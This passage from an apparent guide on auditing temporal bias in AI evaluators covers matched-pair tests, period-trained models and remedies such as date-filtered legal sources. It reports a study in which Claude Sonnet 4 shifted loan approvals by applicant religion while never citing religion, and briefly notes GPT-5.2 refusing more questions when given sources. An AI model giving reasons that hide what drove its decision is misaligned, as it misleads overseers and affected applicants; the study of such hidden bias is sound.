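Yakura and colleagues list style, verbosity, capability and refusals among the differences that accompany a training cutoff. They recommend measuring these and attributing any result to the cutoff and these differences together. Capability matters most for an evaluator. A weak model that can't follow the rubric will choose almost at random, so its preference for twins will be close to 50%, just as a fair model's would be. Researchers should first give both models some easy pairs, such as a letter and the same letter with half its account missing, and continue only if both usually choose the full version.

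The two models should also match in size, amount of training text and kinds of text. Talkie-1930 and its web-trained twin match in the first two but not the third. The test texts should be clean transcriptions, so that familiarity with scanning errors doesn't help either model.

Training a model to follow instructions can undo the separation between periods, because developers often use a modern model to write or grade the example answers, which may pass on modern tastes. Luo and colleagues warn that leaks of values from after a cutoff are hard to detect. Researchers can avoid some of this leakage by testing models before instruction training and comparing the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

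A cleaner experiment would further train two copies of one modern model, one on books from 1875 to 1924 and the other on the same amount of text from recent books of similar kinds. The copies would otherwise be identical, so a difference in their verdicts would come from the added text. The Chronologic researchers did roughly the first half of this when they trained Qwen on old volumes, but they measured its answers about the period, not its verdicts on quality. Training several copies with different amounts of old text would show whether the preference for twins shrinks steadily as the amount grows.

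Period-trained models could also show whether a preference for newer date labels requires training on text from the 2000s. If a model trained on text up to 1930 favours stories labelled 1925 over stories labelled 1850, the preference doesn't require that later text.

### Why reading the reasons is not an audit

Reading an evaluator's written reasons may take less work than any of these tests, but it can miss skew because each reason can look sensible on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same level of debt. It did not give religion as a reason in either answer.

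Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Religion was mentioned in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed, and that count includes answers that mentioned it only to dismiss it. A loan officer who read just one of the two files would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

Dates can work the same way, as Claude 3 Haiku's large and unmentioned shift in the label swaps showed.

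An evaluator's stated reasons can still be useful. In many cases, models cited an attribute so often that Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count it as hidden. If an evaluator keeps calling old letters "unclear", the next test could look into that, perhaps with closely matched pairs. But if the reasons never mention age, the tester has learned very little.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can turn a bias against old items into a bias in their favour, so it needs testing on both old and recent items. The evidence for the usual remedies is uneven, and most of them can make judgments worse when they hide a date that matters.

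#### Hiding the dates

Deleting a date label removes the label's effect, but the old wording remains, and a capable model may still infer the period. When researchers removed the years from old German weather reports, the models' errors hardly changed.

Hiding dates is reasonable for poems, stories and the history society's letters. It is harmful when the date determines which standard applies, as with a 1975 degree, a 1990 SAT score or a guarantee signed in 2016. It is dangerous when someone might act on the text. For example, a parent needs to know that advice on infant sleep dates from 1965. Where possible, a file with its date hidden should keep the information the date conveyed, for example by giving a graduate's rank in the course.

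#### Naming the applicable standard

Giving the model the rule that was in force at the relevant time is the best-supported way to reduce temporal skew. Filtering statutes by date more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's correct conclusions on superseded German law. On law too new for the models to have learned, it raised the share of correct conclusions from 40% to 83% for GPT-5.1 and from 24% to 83% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. So the method doesn't just push models towards older rules.

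When given sources, GPT-5.2 refused to answer 15 of the 113 questions about a single superseded provision, compared with one when it had none. The system may sometimes have selected the wrong provisions.

The larger risk is naming the wrong standard. The German system searched the question for the relevant date, but the Chinese guarantee case has three dates. Huang and colleagues also point out that filtering by date can't handle the exceptions to non-retroactivity. The same error can occur when someone writes one standard into the prompt for a whole batch of files and removes the individual dates. A guarantee from 2022 in a batch marked "apply the law of 1995" would get the wrong rule, and a reviewer couldn't detect the mistake from the file.

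#### Reminders to check dates

A one-line reminder greatly improved several models' results on old Chinese cases, but its effect on new cases is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old cases rose by 0.37 with the short reminder. If old law governs 5% of a firm's cases, that adds about 0.019 to the average score, and a drop of 0.02 on the other 95% would cancel it.

More reasoning is not a dependable substitute for a reminder. Without one, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 on old cases at low effort and 0.329 at maximum effort.

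A reminder to consider the timing of events works badly when dates are hidden, because the evaluator may infer a date from the language. Reminders are also a bad idea for stories and poems, because they draw attention to a date that shouldn't affect the judgment.

#### Converting old scales first

Converting a grade before the evaluator sees it should prevent the evaluator from misreading the scale. No experiment seems to have measured how well this works, but the argument relies on little more than arithmetic and a trustworthy conversion table.

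A converted grade needs a label showing its scale. If a résumé lists an already converted score only as "670 verbal, 1990", an evaluator that knows about the 1995 change might convert it again and get a result well above 700. The grade should also keep its year when the job requires it. A converted mark from a 1990 language exam may be accurate about the applicant's level then, but an employer who wants someone fluent today needs to know how old the mark is.

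#### Human review

People are good at checking test items, as the legal experts and the résumé reviewers showed. They are less certain to correct biased verdicts, because they also disagree about old terms and discriminate against older applicants.

Review works best where the tests have found a problem. The society could swap the date labels on every pair and send a historian the pairs whose verdict changes. If 20% change, the historian reads only a fifth of the pairs. But this would miss mistakes the evaluator makes whatever the date, such as applying the Civil Code to every contract, so the historian should also read a random sample of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same.

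Reviewers need the complete file, including its dates. A reviewer who sees only "Mathematics, grade 1" and the model's explanation can't tell whether the grade was the highest in the CSE or the lowest in the GCSE, and will probably approve the model's interpretation even if it is wrong.
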